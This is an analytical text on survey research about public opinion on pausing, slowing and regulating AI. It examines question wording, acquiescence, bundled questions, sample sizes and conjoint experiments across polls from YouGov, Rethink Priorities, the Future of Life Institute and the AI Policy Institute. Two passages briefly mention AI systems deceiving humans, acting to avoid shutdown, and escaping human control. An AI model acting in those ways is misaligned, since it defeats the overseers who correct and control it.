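On 3 April, soon after the open letter appeared, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed it and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Forty-one percent strongly supported a pause, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% opposed it and 18% didn't know.

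That question quoted only one side. To test whether this had biased the answers, YouGov ran a split-ballot experiment on 7–11 April, randomly giving each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings.

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 57% | 22% |
| The original message about the letter, then the question | 61% | 19% |
| The message, then critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened beneficial research, then the question | 60% | 20% |

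Rethink Priorities gives the range as 58–61% in favour and 19–23% against, a discrepancy probably due to rounding. Either way, the three wordings produced nearly the same answers.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether the message caused the fall in support between YouGov's two April polls. Support fell 8 points, from 69% to 61%, even among people who saw the original wording. The polls differed in other ways. The letter was no longer fresh news by the second poll, which covered only citizens and had just asked them about nine ways humanity might end, including AI. Those questions could have caused an order effect, a change in answers due to what came earlier in the survey. This might also explain why the wordings made so little difference, since a mention of "profound risks" adds little for someone who has spent several minutes thinking about extinction.

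On 14 April the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried a version that it meant to be more neutral. For *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) told respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and briefly gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. They estimate that 51% of US adults would support a pause, 25% would oppose it, 20% are neutral and 4% don't know. Opposition was about one and a half times as common among men as among women.

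Elsey and Moss suggest that their framing may explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls. YouGov's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because adding the critics' reply lowered support by only one percentage point. The neutral option can't fully explain the gap, because among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause in the Rethink Priorities survey, compared with 75% for YouGov's balanced wording. The two surveys also used different panels and different methods of adjusting the sample to match the population, and their results don't show how much each difference contributed.

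A survey of 1,484 Americans on Prolific, the paid research platform that Rethink Priorities had also used, found more people against a pause than for it. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a single statement, "I support a pause on further AI research". The statement doesn't specify a time limit or which kinds of AI to pause, so a respondent could reasonably take it to mean a permanent end to all AI research. Optional videos and letters warning of extinction appeared above the question, which makes the opposition more surprising.

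Respondents' comments show that they filled in the missing details differently. Many wanted a worldwide pause but not one only in America, because they thought China would catch up. One woman agreed only because data centres contribute to climate change, and added that she did not think AI posed an extinction risk. The survey is weak evidence about the country as a whole, because its title announced the subject and people could choose whether to take it based on their interest. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, had advertised only "a survey about current attitudes". Still, the survey is a useful warning that "a pause" can mean several different proposals. The Future of Life Institute's item on superhuman AI describes another, in which development could go ahead only after the AI was proven safe.

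### Comparing net slower scores

The table ranks the polls by net slower score. For pauses, it counts support as slower and opposition as faster.

| Poll | Date | Format | Slower | Faster | Net slower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | Present pace, no "don't know" | 71% | 2% | +69 |
| AI Policy Institute | May 2024 | Slower or faster, no middle | 83% | 17% | +66 |
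| AP-NORC | September 2026 | Present pace | 64% | 8% | +56 |
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | Six-month pause, after message in favour | 69% | 13% | +56 |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | Pause, after both views | 51% | 25% | +26 |
| Verasight | January 2024 | Seven-point scale, after both arguments | 47% | 24% | +23 |
| AI Policy Institute | May 2024 | Agree or disagree with stopping or significantly slowing AI | 50% | 33% | +17 |

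Chance in sampling explains very little of this. If *s* is the slower share, *f* the faster share and *n* the number of respondents, then for a simple random sample:

margin of error of the net score = 1.96 × √((s + f − (s − f)²)/n)

For AP-NORC, *s* + *f* is 0.72 and (*s* − *f*)² is 0.31. The formula gives a margin of error of 2.7 points, or about 3.7 after adjusting for the design effect. Verasight's score has a margin of nearly 6 points on the same basis. The two scores differ by 33 points.

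One advantage of the score over a simple majority figure is that it stays the same if a pollster removes the middle option and the people who would have chosen it split evenly between the two sides. AP-NORC's 64% would become 78% in that case, but its score would remain +56. Adding a "don't know" option also leaves the score unchanged if it draws equally from both sides. It can't do that in a pace poll, because hardly anyone chooses "too slow", so adding it will usually lower the score even if nobody's opinion has changed.

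Pace polls and pause polls count people who like the present pace differently. In a pace poll, they answer "about right" and count toward neither side. In a pause poll, most of them would presumably oppose a pause and count as wanting "faster", even though they don't. If everyone in the AP-NORC sample who said "too fast" supported a pause, and everyone who said "about right" or "too slow" opposed one, the result would be 64% to 35%, a score of +29. That is close to the +26 from Rethink Priorities, so the same opinions could produce two scores 30 points apart.

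The invented example doesn't show that this is what happened, since the real polls were three years apart and AI progressed a great deal in between. Readers also can't use the table to measure the effect of Verasight's two arguments, or how much the institute gained by leaving out a middle option, because each row differs from its neighbours in date, sample and wording.

### Why "too fast" doesn't mean "slow it down"

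A person can judge that AI is developing too fast without recommending that it slow down. A teacher may think that AI is moving too fast for schools but want schools to change faster instead. Another person may regret the pace but believe that no one can change it, or that the people who could would do it badly.

The last view must be fairly common. In Fox News's January poll, 63% of voters had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and about 60% thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. At least 23% must therefore have both thought the pace too fast and doubted the institution that would have to slow it. AP-NORC's respondents also had other aims to weigh against speed. Ortutay and Sanders report that most wanted the government to treat economic growth as highly important, and about half said the same of technological innovation.

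People can also support slowing AI development without saying that it is too fast. In the 2023 AIMS survey, only 49% thought AI was developing too fast, but 71% supported government regulation that slows it down, so at least 22% must have held this combination of views. A few may have thought that AI was fine now but would need restraint later.

Another possible explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) lists one item that read "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and another that replaced "support" with "oppose". The first drew 71% agreement and the second 37%, which add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents agreed with both. The overlap could be much larger. The pace question avoids this problem because it offers opposite answers instead of a statement to agree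 with.

Pollsters who want to report public support for slowing AI should therefore ask about it directly. They can ask about the pace of development first as background. Comparing each respondent's two answers would then show how many of those who say "too fast" want action to slow it.

### What a split-ballot experiment would need to show

YouGov's test of the pause question comes closest to showing whether wording matters, but it was too small to settle much. About 333 people saw each version. The message about the letter appeared to add 4 points of support, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the real effect could be anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 11 points. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. The data rule out a very large effect, but an experiment of this size had less than a one-in-five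 chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points.

Researchers can work out the necessary size in advance. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares they expect under two wordings. Then:

people per wording = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of experiments in which the wording makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. By this formula, detecting a difference between 57% and 61% takes about 2,370 people per wording, seven times as many as YouGov had.

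None of the pollsters discussed here has published such an experiment on the pace question. The two Economist/YouGov polls suggest looking for a drop from 71% to 65% when "don't know" is available. The formula gives about 940 people per wording to detect a drop that size. YouGov's reported margin of 3.5 points for those polls implies a design effect of about 2, so a realistic experiment would need about 1,900 people per wording, or 3,800 altogether.

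The experiment would need to show whether adding a "don't know" option changes the balance among the other answers. A fall in "too fast" wouldn't be enough, because any new option takes answers from the existing ones. If "don't know" draws from "too fast" and "about right" in proportion to their size, polls with and without the option can be compared by leaving out the unsure, which is the assumption behind the first table in this section. If it draws mostly from "about right", many people who choose that answer when "don't know" isn't offered have no opinion, and polls without the option overstate satisfaction with the pace.

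A fuller design would randomly assign respondents to four groups. All four would be asked whether AI is developing "too fast" or "too slow". The first group would also be offered a middle option and "don't know", the second only the middle option, the third only "don't know", and the fourth neither. All four groups should answer on the same days, after the same earlier questions. Everyone would then answer an identical question about what, if anything, should happen to the speed of development. If the groups' answers to that second question differed by more than chance, the options in the first question would have influenced them, and a pollster would do better to ask about action first.

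## Asking about regulation separately from speed

A survey question that combines the speed of AI development with its regulation can't show where people stand on either, because a person's view on one doesn't determine their view on the other. A patient waiting for a treatment may hope that companies work as fast as they can, and still want a regulator to test each model before release. A libertarian may think the same companies are reckless and hope they agree among themselves to slow down, but distrust any agency that tried to make them.

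Take an invented population of 100 people:

| | Strict rules | Light rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Faster development | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people about speed and regulation separately and finds that 55 want slower development and 75 want strict rules. If the poll instead offers only two packages, "slow and strict" and "fast and light", the first matches the views of 45 people and the second matches the views of 15. The other 40 agree with half of each package. "Slow and strict" gets 45% if they all choose "fast and light", and 85% if they all choose "slow and strict". The net slower score, which is the slow share minus the fast share, could therefore fall anywhere from −10 to +70 without anyone changing their opinion.

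The result depends on which dimension people care about more. If everyone chooses based on speed, "slow and strict" gets 55%, and if everyone chooses based on regulation, it gets 75%. The pollster sees only the total, so can't tell whether people wanted slower development or stricter rules.

Even with two questions, the pollster should publish more than the two totals. If 55 out of 100 people want slower development and 75 want strict rules, anywhere from 30 to 55 people could want both. A table showing every combination of answers would give the exact number without asking respondents anything more.

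Some survey respondents want AI development slowed but not regulated, and others want it regulated but not slowed. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of July 2023, support for slowing AI down was 16 points higher than support for a federal agency to regulate it, so at least 16% wanted a slowdown without backing the agency. In Rethink Priorities' survey of April 2023, 70% of respondents thought AI should be regulated, much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but only 51% supported a pause, so at least 19% wanted regulation without backing the pause.

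Tests and approvals take time, so strict rules slow development, and some people who ask for both fast development and strict rules may not have thought of this. A pollster can ask them afterwards what they would give up, using a trade-off question like Gallup's. A pollster who bundles speed and regulation into one question makes that choice for them without telling them.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

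Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives detailed results from the survey behind the "clear mandate" that the Future of Life Institute announced. The polling firm reached the 2,000 respondents by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

Respondents read definitions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level AI" meant AI that works towards complicated goals on its own and matches skilled professionals at many kinds of work, such as treating patients or drafting contracts. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Both definitions mostly describe abilities, as definitions should, but the second also included many researchers' forecast that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Respondents also rated lists of benefits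 and risks, which could have influenced their answers to any later questions.

The survey asked about policy in two formats. Respondents said how much they supported or opposed each of several approaches to advanced AI. They also chose one answer, for each kind of AI, about how it should be developed.

| Format | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% |
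| Support or oppose | Regulation "like pharmaceuticals" | About 73% |
| Support or oppose | An "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe | 64% |
| Choose one, superhuman AI | Never develop it | 30% |
| Choose one, superhuman AI | Develop it only once it is proven safe and controllable | 34% |
| Choose one, superhuman AI | Develop it "as quickly as possible" | 5% |

The institute gets the other 64% in its summary by adding the "never" and "only once proven safe" answers on superhuman AI. The match with support for a pause is a coincidence. The pause would stop all work on advanced AI now, while someone who chose either of these answers might be happy for work on less capable systems to continue.

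The 73% comes from a double-barrelled item. In the invented population, from 45 to 85 people might say they supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, depending on how those who liked only half of it answered. The highlights at the top of the institute's summary report the figure as support for "robust regulation", without the word "slow", although the full phrase appears further down. Someone campaigning for a slowdown could just as fairly have reported that 73% wanted slow development, without mentioning regulation.

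Respondents could also support as many approaches as they liked, and many supported several that don't fit together. Bryson Gillette ranks regulation "like software" third overall, ahead of the pause, so at least 64% must have supported it. About 73% supported regulation like pharmaceuticals, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both, even though a new drug needs a regulator's approval before it goes on sale and most software doesn't. Men and people with household incomes above $100,000 supported the software model most of all.

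Some respondents also supported "unrestricted development", including 52% of those who work in AI. Three other approaches had at least as much support in that group, and heavily regulated development had the most. At least 4% of these workers must therefore have supported both heavily regulated and unrestricted development, and the true overlap could be much larger.

The clearest evidence that the format matters comes from the people who knew least about AI. The firm asked respondents which of 16 things AI can already do, and put the 15% who got seven or fewer right in a low-knowledge group. When asked about unrestricted development on its own, 39% of this group supported it. When they had to choose one answer about superhuman AI, only 23% chose one of the two permissive answers, "as quickly as possible" or "through normal business processes", and only 21% did so for expert-level AI. The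 group contains about 300 people, so its figures have margins of error of 5 or 6 points, but differences of 16 and 18 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

Acquiescence probably explains some of this, since a person without a settled view can easily say yes to each reasonable-sounding proposal. Respondents may also have compared each approach with the present situation instead of with the other approaches. Somebody who thinks there are no rules now could sincerely see both the drug model and the software model as improvements. The second explanation works less well for people who supported both heavy regulation and no restrictions.

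Either way, the results don't support the institute's description of Americans as "preferring oversight akin to pharmaceuticals" to self-regulation by the industry, because the support items didn't have respondents compare the two. To measure that preference, a pollster would have to make people choose, as the AI Policy Institute did when it paired policies against each other.

The question on superhuman AI is stronger evidence, because it offered permissive answers and didn't ask respondents to agree with a statement. Even so, the institute describes the 5% as support for "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". About 11% chose development "through normal business processes", which sounds closer to the status quo. The answers also mix speed with regulation, since "as quickly as possible" is a speed and "normal business processes" is a way of governing. A respondent who wanted superhuman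 AI quickly but under strict rules had no obvious answer to choose.

The institute also reports that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. The knowledge score gives points for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who finds AI alarming is more likely to believe these things, however much they know about it, so the score partly measures the concern it is supposed to explain.

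### Too little, too much or about right

A simpler approach is to ask about regulation alone and offer answers on both sides. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of US adult citizens thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Another 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". The question has no statement to agree with, so acquiescence can't raise any of the figures.

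The survey also asked what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years, so readers can compare the two sets of answers.

| Expected impact of AI | Government has done too little to regulate it |
|---|---|
| Very negative | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% |
| Very positive | 43% |

Pessimists were more likely to want more regulation, but many optimists wanted it too. Only 7% of the sample, about 93 people, expected a very positive impact. Allowing for the survey's design effect, the 43% figure for this group has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 56%. The middle row is better evidence that people can want more regulation without being pessimistic about AI, because about a third of the sample gave that mixed answer.

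The question has its own weaknesses. People judge "too little" against what they believe the government has done, and many may not know. The three answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was recorded as unsure, and some of the 26% who said "about the right amount" may have had no opinion. The question also doesn't measure how strict people want new rules to be. Someone who wants labels on AI-generated images and someone who wants a licence for every large model would both say "too little".

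Some respondents may also have been judging the president. Seventy-seven percent of Democrats said "too little", compared with 53% of Republicans. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. The 65-point gap was large, though it was the smallest for any issue in the survey. A pollster can reduce this problem by asking people what the government should do from now on, rather than asking them to judge what it has done.

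### Scales that combine several items

Academic researchers often ask several similar questions and average the answers, because a single item is easily distorted by its wording. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* does this with the AIMS survey of 2023. Its score for "slowdown support" averages three statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

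- "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development" (average rating 4.88)
- "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" (4.90)
- "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development" (3.40)

The researchers subtracted each answer to the third statement from 8, so that a high number means support for slowing on all three statements. This changes the third statement's average from 3.40 to 4.60. The average across the three statements is then 4.79, somewhat above the neutral point of 4.

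Reversing one of the three statements only partly offsets acquiescence, because the other two point the same way. Someone who answered 6 to every statement would get 6, 6 and 2 after reverse-scoring, for a score of 4.67. That is well above the neutral score of 4 and close to the real average, although this person has expressed no consistent view. A scale with equal numbers of statements on each side would have given them exactly 4. The same researchers' scale for banning advanced AI has no reversed statement, so the same person would score 6 on it.

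The two statements about regulation mirror each other, so readers can use them to estimate the effect of acquiescence. Averaging 4.90 and 4.60 gives 4.75, which suggests that acquiescence moved the typical answer by only about 0.15 points. In percentages, 71% agreed with the "support" version and 63% did not agree with the "oppose" version. The midpoint is 67%, so a majority would probably remain without acquiescence.

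The more serious problem is that "government regulation that slows down AI development" combines regulation and speed. Someone who wants fast development under strict rules should disagree with it, even though they want regulation. Someone who wants companies to slow down without a law should also disagree, but could support a public campaign. Yet *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports almost identical agreement with the campaign (71.3%) and the regulation (71.0%). Perhaps few people distinguished between the two methods, or most reacted to "slow down" and paid little attention to the rest.

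The scale's Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability, is a respectable 0.77. Alpha approaches 1 when people's answers to the different items rise and fall together. But answers can move together because every item contains the same mixture of attitudes, so a high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures a single attitude.

The paper's other results suggest that respondents thought about who would slow AI development. Among people with similar backgrounds, those who trusted the government more were more likely to support a slowdown, and those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. If respondents had considered only speed, there would be little reason for their answers to depend on trust in government.

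Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) explain in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* that the agreement figures, including the 71% who supported slowing AI, leave out people with no opinion, whereas the 49% who thought development was too fast is a share of all respondents. The gap between the two figures therefore overstates how many people supported slowing AI without thinking development was too fast.

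### Eighteen policies in three states

Another way to separate speed from rules is to list specific policies and make slowing down one of them. For *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), Short and Casper asked 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York about 18 proposals in March 2025. A majority supported 17 of them. Labels for AI-generated content were the most popular, with average support of 91%. Slowing the overall pace of AI development came last, at 38%.

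Across all 18 proposals, 75% of answers were supportive. Excluding the proposal to slow AI down, the average was about 77%, roughly twice the support for slowing down. Acquiescence may have raised all the figures, but it can't easily explain the difference between them, because the same people answered every item in the same format. Respondents apparently did not treat "regulate AI" and "slow AI down" as the same request.

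Conservatives were less supportive than liberals, but 67% of their answers still favoured the proposals, compared with 80% for liberals.

The survey is weak evidence about the country, since it had only 300 respondents from three states that usually vote Democratic. Even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 38% would be 5.5 points. Some of the other 62% may have been neutral rather than opposed. The result also conflicts with AIMS, where 71% of those with an opinion supported regulation that slows AI. The AIMS respondents came from the whole country, answered nearly two years earlier and considered different statements. Respondents to the smaller survey may also have found slowing down crude compared with 17 more precise remedies. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of the sample about pace before showing them any other policy.

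### How a conjoint experiment separates the dimensions

Lists of policies show which ones people like, but not how much each feature matters when a real bill combines several. A conjoint experiment is designed for this. With speed and rules as the features, it would work as follows:

1. The researchers choose the versions of each feature, here slower or faster development and strict or light rules.
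2. A computer builds two packages by picking a version of each feature at random.
3. The respondent chooses one package, and repeats the task with new pairs.
4. The researchers take all the packages that contained a given version, such as "slower", and calculate how often people chose them.
5. They subtract the figure for "faster" from the figure for "slower". The difference is the average effect of speed on people's choices.

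The invented population shows why the random mixing helps. Suppose that all 100 people care more about the rules than about the speed.

| The two packages | People who choose the slower one |
|---|---|
| Slow or fast, with the same rules in both | 55 |
| Slow and strict, or fast and light | 75 |
| Slow and light, or fast and strict | 25 |

An ordinary bundled poll only compares slow development under strict rules with fast development under looser rules, and reports 75% support for the slow package. The experiment also asks, equally often, about slow development under looser rules and fast development under strict rules. The slow package gets 25% in that comparison, so its average support is 50%, and the popularity of strict rules isn't counted as support for slower development.

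If the computer never shows two identical packages, the slower one will win 52.5% of the pairs that differ in speed, and the stricter one will win 75% of the pairs that differ in rules. The results correctly show that rules matter much more to these people, but the 52.5% understates the share who want slower development, which is 55%. A conjoint experiment measures how features influence choices, so a pollster who wants to count supporters still has to ask a direct question.

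### Preferences in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation in December 2025. They recruited 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
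- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

These features combine into eight possible proposals. Each respondent compared nine pairs, three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Before each set of three, they read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

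Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. The other features mattered much less. Respondents favored government authorities over technology firms by 2.9 points, and the international level over the national level by the same margin.

The 12.5-point difference understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation in direct comparisons. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't affect the choice. In the other pairs, respondents chose safety over innovation about 61% to 39%. This result doesn't show what share of people prefer safety, because it would appear whether everyone leaned slightly towards safety or 22% of people always chose it and the rest ignored the purpose.

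The next table gives the effects by country in percentage points. A negative number means the effect was in the opposite direction, and parentheses mark effects small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
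| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries prefer safety to innovation, though they note that the Chinese result is not statistically significant. The Indian result isn't either. Both become significant without the survey weights, which were as high as 17 for some Indian respondents, but the evidence for a preference in those two countries is much weaker than elsewhere. In the United States, respondents clearly preferred safety, and it made almost no difference whether the rules were national or international.

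The ratings show why it was worth making people choose. Even the least popular combination, a national scheme by technology firms to promote innovation, averaged about 4.5, above the neutral point of 4. The most popular, an international scheme by governments to protect safety, averaged about 4.8. With only ratings, the researchers could have reported support for every proposal, much as the Future of Life Institute found support for approaches that contradict each other.

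Randomising also protects the results from respondents' habits, such as favouring the first option. Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, an advantage of nearly 12 points over the second, about as large as the effect of safety. This didn't favour any feature, because the computer put each one first and second equally often. A poll that always listed "slow and strict" first would have overstated support for it.

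But randomising doesn't remove every order effect. The preference for government authority was about 4 points stronger in the second set of comparisons than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. The overall effect was 2.9 points, so it must have been close to zero in the first set. Respondents may have needed practice before they noticed who would write the rules, or the earlier comparisons may have changed their minds. The preference for safety didn't change significantly across the sets, which makes it the more dependable result.

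### Adapting the design to speed

The seven-country study didn't vary the speed of development. "Innovation" may suggest speed to many people, but someone could want rules that encourage useful inventions and still want the most powerful models to arrive more slowly. Respondents also couldn't choose to have no regulation, because every proposal was for some kind of regulation. The results are therefore evidence of what respondents think regulation should be for and who should write it, but only indirect evidence of how fast they think AI should develop.

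A version for speed and rules could use the same method. This is an untested example of one pair:

| | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| AI development over the next five years would be | slower than now | faster than now |
| Before releasing a powerful new model, a company would have to | pass a government safety test | do only its own checks |
| The policy would apply in | the United States only | all countries that develop advanced AI |

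Some combinations, such as faster development with a compulsory government test, will look odd to respondents, but they are needed to separate opinions about speed from opinions about regulation. If fast development only ever appeared with light rules, the experiment would have the same flaw as the bundled poll. It would be better to keep the odd combinations and make them believable, for instance by adding that the government would pay for enough staff to finish each test within a month.

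The survey should also include two direct questions, one about speed and one about rules, so that researchers can count how many people want each combination. A random half of the sample should answer these before the conjoint tasks and the other half afterwards. The first half's answers would give the better estimate of public opinion, because those respondents would not yet have seen any packages. A difference between the halves would show whether the tasks had changed people's answers.

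## Choosing the alternatives and stating their costs

Researchers using a conjoint experiment pick the alternatives at random, but in most polls the pollster picks two or three and shows everyone the same ones. This choice can decide the result, because people compare a policy with the other options shown, and the same policy can win easily against one and lose to another.

### The same ban at 57% and at 38%

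The clearest example is an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026 with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. Three of its questions each offered two of three policies on new data centres in the respondent's own community: ban them, allow them with no rules specific to AI, or allow them but make their AI systems follow "guardrails". These guardrails could include safety requirements, security standards and retraining for workers.

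| Policies on offer | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or allow with no AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Ban, or allow with guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Allow with guardrails, or allow with no AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |

The institute described the ban in the same words both times, but support for it fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards. The institute concludes that voters object most clearly to data centres without rules, which is consistent with all three results.

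Another of its conclusions shows how easily people lose track of the alternative. The institute writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept a local data center offered alongside guardrails", but those figures come from the third question, in which both options allowed the data centre. When voters could refuse it, Democrats split evenly between guardrails and the ban, at 44% each, and Republicans chose guardrails by 54% to 29%.

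### Turning pairs into a ranking

The institute used the same method for advanced AI in general, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. Under "no regulation", users of AI would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build in safety and security measures, including guardrails against bioweapons and AI escaping human control. A ban would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe.

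| Policies on offer | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Standards beat both the ban and no regulation, and the ban beats no regulation, so the three results give a complete ranking. Standards are the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that wins every pairwise comparison it is in.

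Majority preferences between pairs of policies don't always form a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank standards first, then a ban, then no regulation. Another third rank the ban first, then no regulation, then standards, and the rest rank no regulation first, then standards, then the ban. Standards would beat the ban by two to one, and the ban would beat no regulation by two to one, but no regulation would beat standards by the same margin. A pollster therefore can't work out the third result from the first two and has to ask about every pair.

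Although 63% chose a ban over no regulation, only 21% chose it over standards. So at least 42% of the sample, two-thirds of those who picked the ban over no regulation, must have preferred standards or been unsure when standards were the alternative. If the institute had offered only the two extremes, it could have reported that 63% of voters wanted to outlaw more powerful AI, and it would not have discovered that a third policy was more popular than either. To its credit, the institute describes the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

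Offering a policy between two extremes gives it an advantage. If people who favour one extreme prefer the middle option to the other extreme (single-peaked preferences), the middle option loses a head-to-head comparison only when more than half of people favour the same extreme. A pollster who wants a policy to win can therefore offer it alongside a stricter option and a laxer one. Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that when its polls presented "that third path, mitigated AI development with guardrails", people overwhelmingly wanted it.

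The 2026 survey contains some evidence that the advantage doesn't fully explain the results. Required review of the most advanced models beat voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards beat company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In both cases the stricter policy won even though the alternative was moderate.

Some polls leave out one side of the argument almost entirely. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, surveyed 750 Republican voters about risky AI systems. ARI (2026) reports that 50% wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines, 41% wanted the government to approve systems as safe before release, and 9% chose "neither". The first two policies are nearly the same. Respondents who favoured voluntary tests, or fines after an accident, had to choose "neither" or a stricter policy than they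 wanted.

ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) has a similar imbalance in a question about China's progress in AI. Of 2,076 registered voters, 47% said this progress threatened national security, 30% said it could harm American businesses and jobs, and 23% were not concerned. The first two answers add up to 77% who were worried, but the question offered two answers that expressed worry and only one that didn't, so the split between security and the economy is more useful than the total.

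### Eight framings from one author

The AI Policy Institute anticipated the criticism that its majority might depend on wording. It compared support for federal oversight across eight questions.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
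| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

These results are good evidence that the majority doesn't depend on one favorable wording. In the three questions that asked for support or opposition, respondents also read critics' arguments that the policy could slow American AI or give the government too much power. Between 59% and 71% still supported it.

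The 19-point range is harder to interpret because the eight questions differ in more than wording. A national security test and a full set of safety standards, for example, are different policies, and people could sensibly prefer one to the other. The institute says it used split-sample experiments for some topics, but the same 1,007 people probably answered all eight questions, because the published results list smaller sample sizes for questions that only some people answered and list none for these eight. If unusually cautious people had joined the panels, all eight figures would be too high.

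More importantly, the institute campaigns for caution and wrote every version. Support ranged from 59% to 78% across the wordings it chose to try. An opponent of regulation might have asked whether a federal agency should be able to delay a new medical tool for two years, and nobody knows what share would have said yes.

The institute also says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but its three main questions don't do this. The description of mandatory standards names two catastrophes they are supposed to prevent and no drawbacks. It is also longer, at 47 words compared with 34 for no regulation. Before reaching these questions, voters had read several references to bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and had answered an agree-or-disagree item that began by asserting "a serious risk of losing control of these systems". Most voters might well have chosen standards anyway, but the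 70-point margin over no regulation is probably larger than balanced descriptions would have produced.

In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its earlier questions and got similar results. The similarity is reassuring about the panels, but it doesn't test the effect of the wording, which YouGov kept the same.

The institute left the survey's least popular support-or-oppose item out of the eight. This was a proposal that the United States work with other countries on shared safety standards, which 55% of voters supported and 26% opposed. The arguments against it included the warning that "adversaries like China" would carry on without restrictions. The institute had a reason to omit the item, since the eight questions concern federal oversight, but it was also the only support-or-oppose item with an argument that a safety measure might help China.

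### What an "even if" clause does

When a question mentions no drawback to an option, respondents may assume there isn't one. Pollsters can correct this with a trade-off question, which usually adds a clause beginning "even if" to each option. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes one of the best-known examples, which Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked in 2025. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) gives the result of another, from that year's Axios Harris poll. A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters included a third in May 2026.

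| Poll | Cautious option and its cost | Faster option and its cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9%, 11% unsure |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs take longer | Companies develop AI quickly to speed breakthroughs, even if they make mistakes | 77% to 23% |
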